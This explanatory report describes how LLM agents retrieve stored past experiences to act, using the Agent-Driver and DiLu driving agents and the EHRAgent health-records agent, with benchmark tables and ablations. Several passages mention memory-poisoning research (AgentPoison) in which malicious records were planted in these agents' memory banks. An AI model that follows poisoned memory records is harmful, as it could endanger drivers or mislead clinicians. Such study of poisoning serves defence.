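# LLM agents that act on retrieved past experiences: how they work and fail in driving and health records

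## What it means for an agent to act on past experience

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes a piece of text (the prompt) and continues it. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model, called the agent's base model, chooses actions and receives their results until it has finished a task. On its own, a base model retains nothing between calls. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory, which has to relearn the layout of the code every Monday and may retry the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

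One remedy is to keep past cases and look them up. The agent has a memory bank, a searchable collection of experience records, each of which pairs a past task with what the agent (or a human) did about it. When a new task arrives, the agent finds similar records and shows them to the base model as examples, without changing the model itself. The examples help when they are sound and really do resemble the new task.

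### The loop, step by step

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, write the memory bank as

D = {(q1, e1), (q2, e2), ..., (qN, eN)}

where each q is a task, each e is the agent's execution of that task, and N is the number of records. For a new task q, the agent picks the K records whose tasks look most like q, places them in the prompt, and has the base model generate a new execution e. The pair (q, e) may then join D.

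Suppose an online shop runs an agent of this kind, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a replacement. The agent first passes the message through an encoder, usually a separate and smaller model, which turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together. The agent has already encoded every old message in the bank in the same way. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who built the AgentPoison attack on such agents, note that agents typically use one encoder for both the new task and the stored ones, whereas document search often uses separate encoders for questions and documents.

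The agent then needs a measure of closeness, and the usual one is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

that is, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists taken as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the kettle message be (3, 4), an old message about a cracked teapot (4, 3), and an old message about a forgotten password (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5. The kettle and the teapot score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, while the kettle and the password score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. With K = 1, the agent retrieves the teapot.

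The score compares only the tasks. Whether the agent handled the teapot correctly plays no part in it.

The teapot record now goes into the prompt as a demonstration, an example for the base model to follow. It shows that the agent looked up the order, checked that delivery fell within the past seven days, and sent a replacement. The kettle message comes below it. Language models tend to continue in the manner of the examples in their prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training). So the model generates a plan to look up the order, check the date, and send a replacement.

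The model only produces text, so it can't do any of these things itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request, such as "find the order for this customer", that other software carries out. The order system returns a delivery date, the date goes into the prompt, and the model writes the next call. A badly copied plan has no outside effect until other software carries out one of its tool calls, such as a request to ship a parcel.

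Finally the agent may store the kettle case as a new record. Du writes this step as an update,

M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t), a(t), o(t), r(t))

in which M is the memory, x the input, a the action, o the feedback from the environment and r any signal of success. The function U can do more than append: it can also merge entries, resolve contradictions or delete. The loop feeds itself, since past actions fill the memory and the memory steers future actions. If the teapot record had left out the date check, the kettle reply would probably leave it out too, and the bank would then hold two bad precedents.

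Agents differ in how often they search memory and write to it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes some systems that search memory once, when a task begins, and others that search again whenever the context requires it. Some systems write to memory only when a task ends, while others write throughout the task.

### Episodes, facts and rules

The standard vocabulary for an agent's memory comes from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023), which distinguishes four kinds. Working memory holds the information available for the current decision. Episodic memory holds experience from earlier decisions. Semantic memory holds knowledge about the world. Procedural memory holds know-how, partly in the base model's weights and partly in the agent's code.

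Du uses product returns to show how these fit together. Each return request is an episode. After hundreds of them, the agent might form a general statement, for instance that goods reported damaged within seven days qualify for an express replacement. That statement is semantic memory, and a stored script for processing a return is procedural memory. Du adds that most current systems manage only two of these layers well, and that the step from many episodes to one general statement is fragile and hard to check.

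The agents in this report rely mainly on episodes, which age differently from facts. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that newer evidence should replace a stored fact, while an experience should fade unless the agent turns it into a lasting habit. If the shop extends its limit from seven days to fourteen, someone can correct one line of policy, but the old episodes all still show a seven-day check and still match new complaints about broken crockery. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign, because a wrong entry can remain highly relevant in meaning.

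Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier to let an agent rewrite its own procedures than to let it add episodes, since new code can introduce bugs or defeat the designers' intentions. This is right but incomplete, because an episode in the prompt works rather like a procedure. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the output tends to resemble the old output, a tendency they named experience following. An agent that can write episodes freely can therefore change its behaviour a good deal without changing its code.

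### Document search and retraining

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model. An agent that retrieves past experiences works in much the same way, using embeddings and a similarity search to find text to add to the prompt. According to Hu and colleagues, the two have traditionally differed in where the contents come from. Classical RAG draws on documents that somebody else maintains, while an agent's memory grows out of its own actions and their results. Hu and colleagues also concede that the boundary has blurred and that some systems are described as both.

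Failures are probably easier to understand through a different contrast, which is that a model mostly uses a retrieved document for facts to state and a retrieved experience as an example of what to do. An error in an encyclopedia article may lead the model to write a wrong sentence. When a stored case contains an error, the model sees a complete example of a task done wrong, including the tool calls, and that task looks just like the present one.

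The other way to make a model learn from experience is retraining (or fine-tuning), in which engineers adjust its weights using examples of good behaviour or a reward signal. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks as heavy computation, the need for large amounts of data and the danger of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities. Adding a record to a memory bank takes very little computation and affects the next task. People can also read, correct or delete a record, which nobody can do with a single lesson spread across billions of weights.

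A record helps only if the search finds it, and every retrieved record takes up room in the prompt. *REM* (2026), on memory for coding agents, cautions that adding past experience to a prompt has drawbacks, citing earlier findings that irrelevant input makes language models perform worse and that they use long prompts unevenly.

### From case-based reasoning to ReAct and Reflexion

The loop is much older than language models. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, surveyed a field that had already been producing working systems for a decade. The first system they counted as a case-based reasoner was CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. They reduced the method to four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution, and retain whatever seems likely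 to help later.

Aamodt and Plaza open with the example of a physician who sees a new patient and remembers one from two weeks earlier. The physician reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment, which they consider reasonable if the patients were similar in important symptoms rather than, say, hair colour. An embedding search does not ensure that the cases it retrieves are similar in the features that matter.

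Three of the four steps carry over easily to LLM agents. Retrieval becomes a search over embeddings, reuse becomes in-context learning, and retaining becomes writing a record. Revision carries over less easily. In the 1994 scheme, the system tries the proposed solution in the real world or has a teacher evaluate it, and repairs it if it fails, before storing it in the case base. An LLM agent can skip this step and store an untested answer.

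The acting half of the modern loop took shape in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method in which the model alternates between written thoughts, actions and observations of what the actions returned. In the question-answering tests, the model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. Its weights stayed fixed, and it worked from six human-written worked examples for one set of questions and three for another. More examples did not help. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ReAct with one or two examples beat systems trained on thousands of tasks or more, by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively.

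Yao and colleagues credited ReAct's success to the interleaving of thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. Based on experiments on ALFWorld, it attributes the success to the close similarity between the example problems and the test problems. Even changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms hurt performance. If this is correct, agents with memory are right to search for the most similar past case, but their competence may not extend far beyond the cases they have stored.

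ReAct used fixed examples, and *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added notes that the agent writes itself. After a failed attempt, a language model reads the log and writes a short account of what went wrong, and the agent tries the same task again with that note in its prompt. On ALFWorld, ReAct with Reflexion completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds, while ReAct alone stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The agent usually kept only one to three notes, so it didn't need to search them. In a question-answering test, the written reflections added 8 percentage points beyond the gain from including the latest attempt in the prompt.

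### Raw cases or distilled lessons

That small result was an early sign of the main design question of 2025 and 2026, which was whether an agent should store its experiences or the lessons it drew from them. Aamodt and Plaza had favoured keeping cases, arguing that it is usually easier to retain a concrete experience than to generalize from it.

Memento stays close to the 1994 scheme. It keeps a growing bank of cases, each holding a situation, the action taken and the reward, and its behaviour follows one equation:

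π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over all cases c in M

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s with memory M, μ is the probability that it retrieves case c, and p is the probability that the base model chooses a after seeing c. Since the base model is frozen, p never changes. The agent can learn, rightly or wrongly, only by changing how it chooses cases (μ) or which cases it stores (M). Zhou and colleagues trained μ on rewards instead of relying on similarity alone. They found that the case memory added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those the agent had met before.

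Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, took the opposite course. Their agent has a language model judge whether each run succeeded, then writes short general lessons from successes and failures alike and retrieves those. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, they compared three base models with no memory, with raw past runs and with distilled lessons:

| Base model | No memory | Raw past runs | Distilled lessons |
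|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |

Raw runs added less than two points in every row. This is in slight tension with Du's claim that having memory often matters more than the choice of base model, because switching from Flash to Pro without memory added 6.2 points, far more than raw runs added to either. Du's strongest figure comes from MemoryArena, a benchmark whose later sessions depend on earlier ones. On that benchmark, replacing active memory with a long prompt cut completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. The value of memory seems to depend heavily on how much a new task relies on earlier ones.

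Newer work tends to favour distilled lessons, but the question is not settled. *REM* cites evidence that abstract procedures carry over more reliably than detailed logs, but *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) observes that most systems still use past cases as plain examples in the prompt. Lessons can also be wrong, or hold only in the situation they came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (November 2026) links each lesson to the evidence behind it so that the agent can check whether the lesson fits the current task. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing AI research, retained experience helped when it preserved something that a fresh agent would struggle to recover in the time available. It hurt when it committed the agent to an early misjudgement or to a direction that a fresh start would have improved on.

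### Why driving and hospital records

The rest of this report uses two research systems as worked examples. Agent-Driver plans the path of a car, and EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions from electronic health records. Both store past cases in fairly raw form. Their designers published them in enough detail to follow each step, and other researchers have repeatedly used them to study how memory fails. Xiong and colleagues ran EHRAgent on 2,392 questions and Agent-Driver on 2,000 scenes to see what happens as a memory bank grows. Chen and colleagues planted malicious records in the memory of both systems.

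A question about hospital records has a definite answer, so a stored case is either right or wrong, whereas the error in a planned driving path is a matter of degree, measured by how far the path strays from the one a human driver took. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, the hospital agent retrieved four past cases for each question and the driving agent only one, so the driving agent had no other case to compare with a bad match.

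Those tests mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model much weaker than current ones, so the success rates are best read as a record of past performance. Xiong and colleagues also simplified the driving agent by replacing its two-step search for past scenes with a single step, so their driving results apply to that simpler version.

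## A driving agent that consults tools and past scenes

Software for self-driving cars has traditionally worked in three fixed stages. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning computes a path that avoids them. In *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2024) objected that this design leaves out most of what people know about driving. In their example, a ball bounces into a quiet street. A human driver slows down in case a child follows, while a system that reacts only to detected objects may carry on until its sensors pick up the child.

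Agent-Driver keeps the neural networks for perception and prediction but uses a language model to select which information to request from them. The base model is a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it receives no camera images. The networks turn sensor data into object positions, predicted movements, a map and an occupancy grid, an estimate of which patches of ground are occupied. A library of functions then converts selected parts of this output into text.

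The memory bank comes from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. Each record pairs a description of a moment on the road with the path the human driver then took. In these experiments the agent imitated human drivers and did not add its own drives to the bank, though Mao and colleagues note that new human demonstrations are easy to add.

### One scene, from detection to path

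Mao and colleagues print the full text of one scene. The car is rolling straight ahead at 0.92 metres per second, slower than walking pace, and braking. Each position is the distance in metres to the right of the car, followed by the distance ahead.

The program first prompts the model to decide whether it needs object detection. The model outputs yes, receives a list of five functions, and calls the one that reports objects in front. The function returns two cars, one ahead on the right at (4.36, 9.56) and one ahead on the left at (−3.70, 13.08). The model then requests predictions for both. According to the prediction network, the right-hand car will stay where it is, while the left-hand car will cross to (0.57, 21.35) within three seconds, almost directly in front. The model skips occupancy information and requests the distance to the road's edges, 7.5 metres on the left and 4.0 on the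 right.

Mao and colleagues report more than 20 functions, though their tables list 20: five for detection, five for prediction, eight for the map and two for occupancy. Calling only some of them keeps the prompt short. When the researchers removed the function library and gave the model every perception result, the input roughly doubled in length.

Next the agent consults its memory, adding five general rules to the prompt, such as keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. It also narrows the memory bank to three scenes by comparing the car's motion and goal, and the model picks one. The chosen scene closely matches the car's current motion, and the car in it was also braking, at 0.97 metres per second. The reason for braking matches less well, because that car had another vehicle 9.5 metres ahead in its lane and a stationary truck beyond it, whereas here the lane ahead is still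 empty.

The model now lists both cars as notable objects and predicts that each will enter the self-driving car's safety zone. It then selects a driving plan from a fixed menu that combines a behaviour with a description of speed. The six behaviours are moving forward, turning left, turning right, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, and stopping. The six speed descriptions range from quick acceleration to deceleration to zero. Stopping needs no speed description, so there are 5 × 6 + 1 = 31 plans. The model chooses to move forward while decelerating.

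Finally, a separate copy of the model writes the planned path as text, in the form of six waypoints half a second apart. Here it is beside the path from the retrieved scene:

| Time | Retrieved path | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | (0.01, 0.98) | (0.01, 0.77) |
| 1.0 s | (0.01, 1.87) | (0.01, 1.43) |
| 1.5 s | (0.02, 2.40) | (0.02, 1.92) |
| 2.0 s | (0.02, 2.64) | (0.02, 2.27) |
| 2.5 s | (0.02, 2.76) | (0.02, 2.47) |
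| 3.0 s | (0.02, 2.86) | (0.02, 2.57) |

All six sideways coordinates are the same to the centimetre, and the forward ones are 21 to 48 centimetres smaller. This is consistent with experience following, but a single scene can't prove that the model copied, since a car creeping straight ahead has few other sensible paths.

Mao and colleagues fine-tuned only the copy of the model that writes waypoints, training it on human driving paths. When they used in-context learning for this step instead, the planned paths were on average 1.90 metres from the human ones, compared with 0.74 metres after fine-tuning, and the collision rate rose from 0.21% to 0.79%. So much of Agent-Driver's skill at drawing paths comes from fine-tuning rather than from retrieved examples.

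### The collision check

Before the agent outputs a path, ordinary software tests it. The software places the car at each waypoint and looks for obstacles within a safety margin on the occupancy grid. If it finds none, the path stands. Otherwise it searches for a new path τ that minimises

|τ − τ̂|² + Σ (λ / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−d² / (2σ²))

where τ̂ is the model's original path and the sum runs over every waypoint and every obstacle point near it, with d the distance between the two. The first term keeps the new path close to the old one. The second puts a smooth hill of cost around each obstacle point. A waypoint on top of an obstacle point pays the full height of the hill, a waypoint at distance σ pays about 61% of it, and one at 3σ pays about 1%. The constant λ sets how high the hills are, and therefore how far the software will bend the path to get away from them.

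In one of the paper's illustrations, a truck ahead is slowing down, and this step pulls the last waypoint back from 7.39 metres to 6.21. Mao and colleagues call the step self-reflection, a slightly misleading name because the language model plays no part in the correction. The obstacle points come from the agent's perception networks, so their mistakes carry over into the check.

Those mistakes can affect how the agent drives. In the paper's failure cases, the detection network had misjudged the heading of buses and other large vehicles, and in one case the error made the agent speed up instead of slowing down. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that strong reasoning can make up for differences in perception. The evidence for that claim is that the average collision rate stayed between 0.21% and 0.24% when other perception networks were swapped in. The average may well be stable, but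 a model that only reads text has little chance of noticing that the detection network got a bus's heading wrong.

### Recorded roads and simulated roads

Mao and colleagues tested the agent in two ways. In an open-loop test, the agent plans a path from a moment in a recorded drive, and the test compares that path with what the human driver did next. It also checks whether the path would have hit anything, given where the other vehicles went. The plan never affects the scene, so if the agent plans to drift towards the kerb, the next test moment still begins with the car where the human had put it.

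On nuScenes, Agent-Driver had an average collision rate of 0.21%, against 0.31% for UniAD, a leading driving network of the time. Its average distance from the human path was 0.74 metres, against 1.03. The collision rate is about a third lower, but the difference comes to only about six of the 6,019 scenes in the validation set. This collision measure counts only collisions with vehicles, so a path through a pedestrian doesn't worsen the score. A second version also counts pedestrians and averages over time differently. On that version, Agent-Driver scored 0.09%, against 0.14% for a network called VAD.

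In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what happens next, so small errors can build up. Mao and colleagues ran such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator, on ten short routes through busy intersections. For this test, they took the perception networks from another system and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The simulator reports route completion, which is the share of the route the car covers, and a driving score, which is route completion reduced by penalties for collisions, running red lights, missing stop signs and similar faults.

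| System | Route completion | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 86.74 | 55.14 |
| VAD | 87.26 | 64.29 |
| Agent-Driver | 91.37 | 57.33 |

Mao and colleagues describe the driving score as on par with earlier systems. That is fair for ST-P3, but VAD scored seven points higher. Dividing the driving score by route completion gives a rough estimate of the penalties, which took away over a third of Agent-Driver's credit and about a quarter of VAD's. Agent-Driver got further along the routes than VAD but committed more or worse faults. On recorded drives, however, Agent-Driver had done better than VAD on collisions.

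One possible reason for the discrepancy is a weakness in open-loop tests that Jiang-Tian Zhai, Zhiqi Li and their respective co-authors pointed out in 2023. A car travelling at ten metres per second on a straight road will usually be about thirty metres further along after three seconds, so a planner that just continues the car's current motion can score well without using any information about the road.

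In reply, Mao and colleagues tested one version of the agent that received only the car's own state, such as its speed and steering, and another that received everything except that. All the agents in this comparison learned from 10% of the training data.

| Planner | Average distance from human path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own state only | 0.93 m | 0.32% |
| Agent-Driver without own state | 1.00 m | 0.32% |
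| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| Agent-Driver | 0.80 m | 0.23% |

They conclude that Agent-Driver does not rely only on the car's own motion, and the last row supports them. But the first row is good evidence for the objection, because a planner with no information about other road users came closer to the human path than UniAD did and collided at practically the same rate. If such a planner can match a leading system, the test does not measure much of what makes driving hard.

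The 0.23% collision rate in the last row was measured with the collision check. Without the check, the full agent collided in 0.35% of cases, slightly more often than the planner given only its own state. The paper does not specify whether that planner also had the check. If it did not, the check alone could account for the whole difference in collisions, though not for the difference in distance.

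### What the past scene is worth

Mao and colleagues removed parts of the agent one at a time to see which mattered, again using 10% of the training data. They turned off the collision check in every row but the last so that it would not hide the other effects.

| Version | Average distance from human path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All parts, check off | 0.79 m | 0.35% |
| No traffic rules | 0.79 m | 0.37% |
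| No naming of notable objects | 0.80 m | 0.38% |
| No tool library | 0.80 m | 0.40% |
| No driving plan | 0.81 m | 0.40% |
| No past scene | 0.81 m | 0.42% |
| All parts, check on | 0.80 m | 0.23% |

Removing the past scene hurt performance more than removing any other single part, which suggests that retrieving experience helps. The effect was small, though: the collision rate rose by 0.07 percentage points, or about four scenes in the validation set, and the paths moved two centimetres further from the human ones. The collision check, which consists of a few lines of geometry, made a difference of 0.12 points.

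The past scene may have more influence than these figures suggest. The model that writes the waypoints had already learned from human drives in the same collection, so removing the retrieved scene does not remove everything the model learned from such scenes. This kind of ablation measures how much a good example adds to a trained planner, but a bad example could still hurt the planner much more than a good one helps it. Later researchers tested this by planting misleading scenes in Agent-Driver's memory.

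Mao and colleagues could not get accurate timings through OpenAI's interface, and they acknowledge they do not know whether the agent could run fast enough for real-time commercial driving. In the scene above, the agent needed ten replies from a language model to plan a three-second path, and most of those replies had to wait for the one before.

### DiLu learns from its own crashes

Agent-Driver's records came from human drivers, but the agent in *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gathers its own. DiLu drives in Highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, and once per simulated second it chooses one of five actions: speed up, slow down, keep its speed, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. The simulator gives it the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles, so it doesn't have to perceive them itself.

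DiLu's memory bank starts with five examples that the researchers wrote by hand. Each record pairs a description of the traffic with the reasoning that led to a decision. After a run without a crash, DiLu stores a few of its decisions unchanged. After a crash, it gives the faulty decision and the reasoning behind it to GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, which does the driving. GPT-4 explains the mistake and writes a corrected decision, which DiLu stores.

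A run counts as a success if the car survives 30 decisions. Without any examples in its prompt, the agent never succeeded, and its median run ended in fewer than five decisions. With five examples in its prompt, drawn from a bank of 40 records, it completed nearly every run. This effect is far larger than the one in Agent-Driver, probably because DiLu's driving model had no fine-tuning to compensate for missing examples.

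Wen and colleagues also compared DiLu with GRAD, a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). With 40 records, DiLu succeeded in 70% of runs, and GRAD reached 69% after 600,000 training episodes. When the researchers moved both to a wider motorway with denser traffic, DiLu's success rate fell to 35% and GRAD's to 10%. Each setting had only ten test scenarios, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but GRAD's drop is large.

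Corrected mistakes seem to help DiLu, and perhaps help more per record than successes do. Wen and colleagues started with a bank of 20 records, which gave a median of 10 decisions. Adding 12 successes raised the median to 24.5, and adding six corrections instead raised it to 21.5. Adding both also gave 24.5, with some improvement among the worst runs. Each correction is GPT-4's opinion of what the right decision was, and the paper describes no step in which DiLu replays the scene to see whether that decision would have avoided the crash.

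DiLu took five to ten seconds to make each decision. The simulator could wait that long, but a car on a motorway at 100 kilometres per hour would travel 140 to 280 metres in that time.

Others extended the same design. *AgentsCoDriver* (2024), for example, gave cooperating cars separate memories for common sense, past experience and reflection.

### Tools without a store of cases

The next well-known systems kept Agent-Driver's tools but dropped its past scenes. They also replaced the text-only base model with a vision-language model, which can process images of the road directly as well as text.

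In *AgentThink*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to call tools as it reasons. Its tool library, inspired by Agent-Driver, has the same kinds of functions for detection, prediction, occupancy and maps. The model was trained first on examples written by GPT-4o and then with reinforcement learning. On DriveLMM-o1, a set of questions about driving scenes, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 37.81% for the base model to 71.35% after training. Because the gain came from training, what the model learned about using tools is stored in its weights, not in a memory bank.

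*DriveAgent-R1* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the Chinese car maker Li Auto, describes a driving model that decides whether it needs tools. The model starts with the front camera view, the car's speed and a navigation instruction. It reasons in text alone when the scene is simple, but in a difficult scene it can fetch another camera view, zoom in on part of an image, estimate depth or locate objects in three dimensions. In one example, it zooms in on a vehicle ahead, finds that the vehicle has been in a minor collision, and plans to slow down and then stop.

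A model that can call tools may call them needlessly. To discourage this, Zheng and colleagues had the model produce several answers for each training scene, some with tools and some without, and rewarded tool use only when the answer beat the average text-only answer by a margin. They report that the resulting small, three-billion-parameter model is competitive with GPT-5 and with human drivers. They measured agreement with labels derived mainly from how the recorded car moved, so this is again an open-loop result. The model outputs four pairs of speed and direction covering eight seconds, which is coarser than Agent-Driver's waypoints.

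Before any of this, Zheng and colleagues trained the model on 530,000 questions and answers about real traffic images to make it attend to what the cameras show. They cite studies in which general vision-language models planned from short text cues and neglected the images, much as a planner can extrapolate the car's own motion without using the view of the road.

### Two kinds of memory in 2026

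In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, Chen, Jia and Zhong (2026) returned to stored experience and combined it with 20 tools, several of which have the same names as tools in Agent-Driver. Their seven-billion-parameter model has a long-term memory that began with 23,388 entries on traffic rules and driving knowledge. They then added lessons from earlier runs. Each lesson records the kind of scene it applies to, the risks, the successful reasoning and the tools that helped. The model receives the four best matches. It also has a short-term memory that summarizes how the objects around the car moved between the last two sets of camera images.

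They measured the two separately, on the same questions that Qian and colleagues had used:

| Memory | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.16% |
| Long-term only | 75.20% |
| Short-term only | 76.91% |
| Both | 79.09% |

Past experience added three points on its own and about two on top of the short-term memory. A summary of the present scene added more. But when the researchers froze the model and let its long-term memory grow with lessons from runs that had passed a check, accuracy rose to 82.66% over nine rounds, then fell slightly in the tenth.

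Chen, Jia and Zhong blocked the agent from retrieving any entry from the scene being tested, a precaution that applies to any test of stored driving scenes. Each scene in the collection has about forty frames, and neighbouring frames look almost alike. Without the block, the agent could retrieve a frame from a moment earlier and appear to have learned from experience. The researchers tested the agent only on answering questions and left closed-loop driving to future work.

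Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of stored cases. Their group, at NVIDIA and the University of Illinois, includes Marco Pavone, who also co-authored Agent-Driver. In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, they argue that examples from earlier drives don't help a car remember the current one. At an all-way stop, for example, the car has to know which vehicle arrived first, and it can't learn that from past intersections.

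Showing the model more video would help, but the computation grows quickly. With four cameras, ten images per second and 200 tokens (the units in which a model processes its input) per image, 0.4 seconds of video takes 3,200 tokens and four seconds takes 32,000. Because the model compares every token with every other, ten times as many tokens means a hundred times as many comparisons. Yan and colleagues' agent, AD-Memo, instead writes short notes about important objects and reads them at later steps. The notes cover around ten seconds, which they consider enough for many situations because objects on the road come and go within seconds, while the task stays the same.

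Their argument and the table above both suggest that, for driving, a record of the past few seconds may be more useful than a record of another day. The two serve different purposes, though, and an agent could use both.

### Language models in real cars

AD-Memo is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. Yan and colleagues describe such models as one of the prevailing approaches to autonomous driving. These models learn to drive from driving data, as does *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model that its developers adapted to driving while preserving most of its general abilities.

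*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) lists three language-model systems that have been used in real vehicles. Talk2Drive turns a passenger's spoken requests into settings for an existing driving system. DriveVLM proposes decisions and a rough path, which a conventional planner then refines. LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, is a vision-language-action model that has driven on public roads. None of the three looks up past drives, as the paper describes them. Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain't Waymo*, doesn't mention any such lookup at Waymo or Tesla either. She writes that their cars rely on purpose-built systems and enormous amounts of driving data. Agent-Driver and DiLu drove only in recordings and simulators.

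Ramabadran and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could drive a real car without special training. They connected four models to a Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, while a human kept a foot over the brake. The models had three tools: one to view the camera images and the car's state, one to set steering, speed and duration, and one to stop. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation, and after each failure the researchers asked it to reflect on what had gone wrong.

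| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, on a course that Ramabadran and colleagues expect a person to drive in well under a minute. This is closed-loop driving, a clear advance on models that could only propose paths for recorded scenes. The experiment also measured the delay that Mao and colleagues could not. The median wait before a steering command was 4.9 seconds for Astra and 22.2 seconds for Fable. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically moved about four metres since the camera took the picture the command was based on.

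Each model's past attempts stayed in its conversation, much as Reflexion keeps notes on failures, though the experiment had no memory bank. After its first attempt, Astra proposed shorter, slower movements near bends. On its second, it followed that plan, looked at the cameras 33 times instead of 13, and finished the course. With only one trial per model, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to luck or familiarity with the course.

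Grok and Sol diagnosed their failures about as accurately but hardly improved. Sol had been using the colour of the cones to judge which side of the lane it was on. It identified this as the decisive error and began its third attempt with a plan to ignore colour and follow the line of cones. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and ended up in the same place as before.

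## A hospital-records agent that writes code from past successes

Like DiLu, EHRAgent collects its own experience. It answers questions about patients from electronic health records (EHRs), the medical histories that hospitals keep in databases. It writes a short program for each question, and programs that gave the right answer become examples for later questions. *EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents the agent as a way for clinicians to query a database in plain English instead of relying on a data engineer.

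### Why hospital databases are hard to question

A hospital database consists of many linked tables. MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012, has separate tables for admissions, prescriptions and laboratory results. Each patient and each admission has an identifying number that links the tables. Many columns hold codes instead of names. For example, a row of laboratory results contains the number of a test, and a separate dictionary table contains the test's name.

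Suppose a clinician wants to know how many patients received aspirin within two months of having a catheter placed in a vein. The program has to look up the code for the procedure, find the admissions that included it, identify the patients admitted, compare dates with the prescriptions table, and count each patient once. A mistake at any step still produces a number, and it will probably look plausible.

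Shi and colleagues tested the agent on three sets of questions:

| Question set | Questions | Tables | Average rows per table | Average tables per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 580 | 17 | 81,000 | 2.52 |
| eICU | 580 | 10 | 152,000 | 1.74 |
| TREQS | 996 | 5 | 498,000 | 1.48 |

The eICU data come from more than 200,000 admissions to intensive-care units across the United States in 2014 and 2015. The first two sets belong to EHRSQL, a benchmark based on questions gathered from over 200 hospital staff. TREQS also uses MIMIC-III data, but software generated its questions from templates, and they cover a narrower range.

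### One question, step by step

One of the questions was how many times patient 85895 had received a pH test in the past month.

The agent first has a language model read descriptions of every table and column and write short notes on where the relevant data should be. Here the notes should point to the table of laboratory results and the dictionary of laboratory tests.

Next the agent searches its memory bank for the four past questions worded most like the new one. It started with four solutions that the researchers had written by hand, none of them for a "count the number of times" question. The search replaced these with solutions to four such questions, about a saline prescription, a dextrose infusion, an operation on a broken forearm and a heart catheterisation. None of the four involved a laboratory test, so the retrieved programs show how to count events for one patient but not which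 table to count them in, and the agent depends on its notes for that.

The model then writes a program in Python. If q is the question, the first version of the code is

C(0) = LLM([I; T; E(q); q; B(q)])

where I stands for the table descriptions, T for the definitions of the available tools, E(q) for the four retrieved examples and B(q) for the notes. The tools load a table, filter it, read or summarise a column, do arithmetic, calculate dates, and run queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A correct program for the pH question would find the code for the test, keep only the rows for this patient and the past month, and count them.

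Writing code also saves steps. To add up a patient's doses of a diabetes drug over two admissions, EHRAgent wrote a loop that covered both, while a ReAct agent loaded the prescriptions table, filtered it and read off the dose separately for each one.

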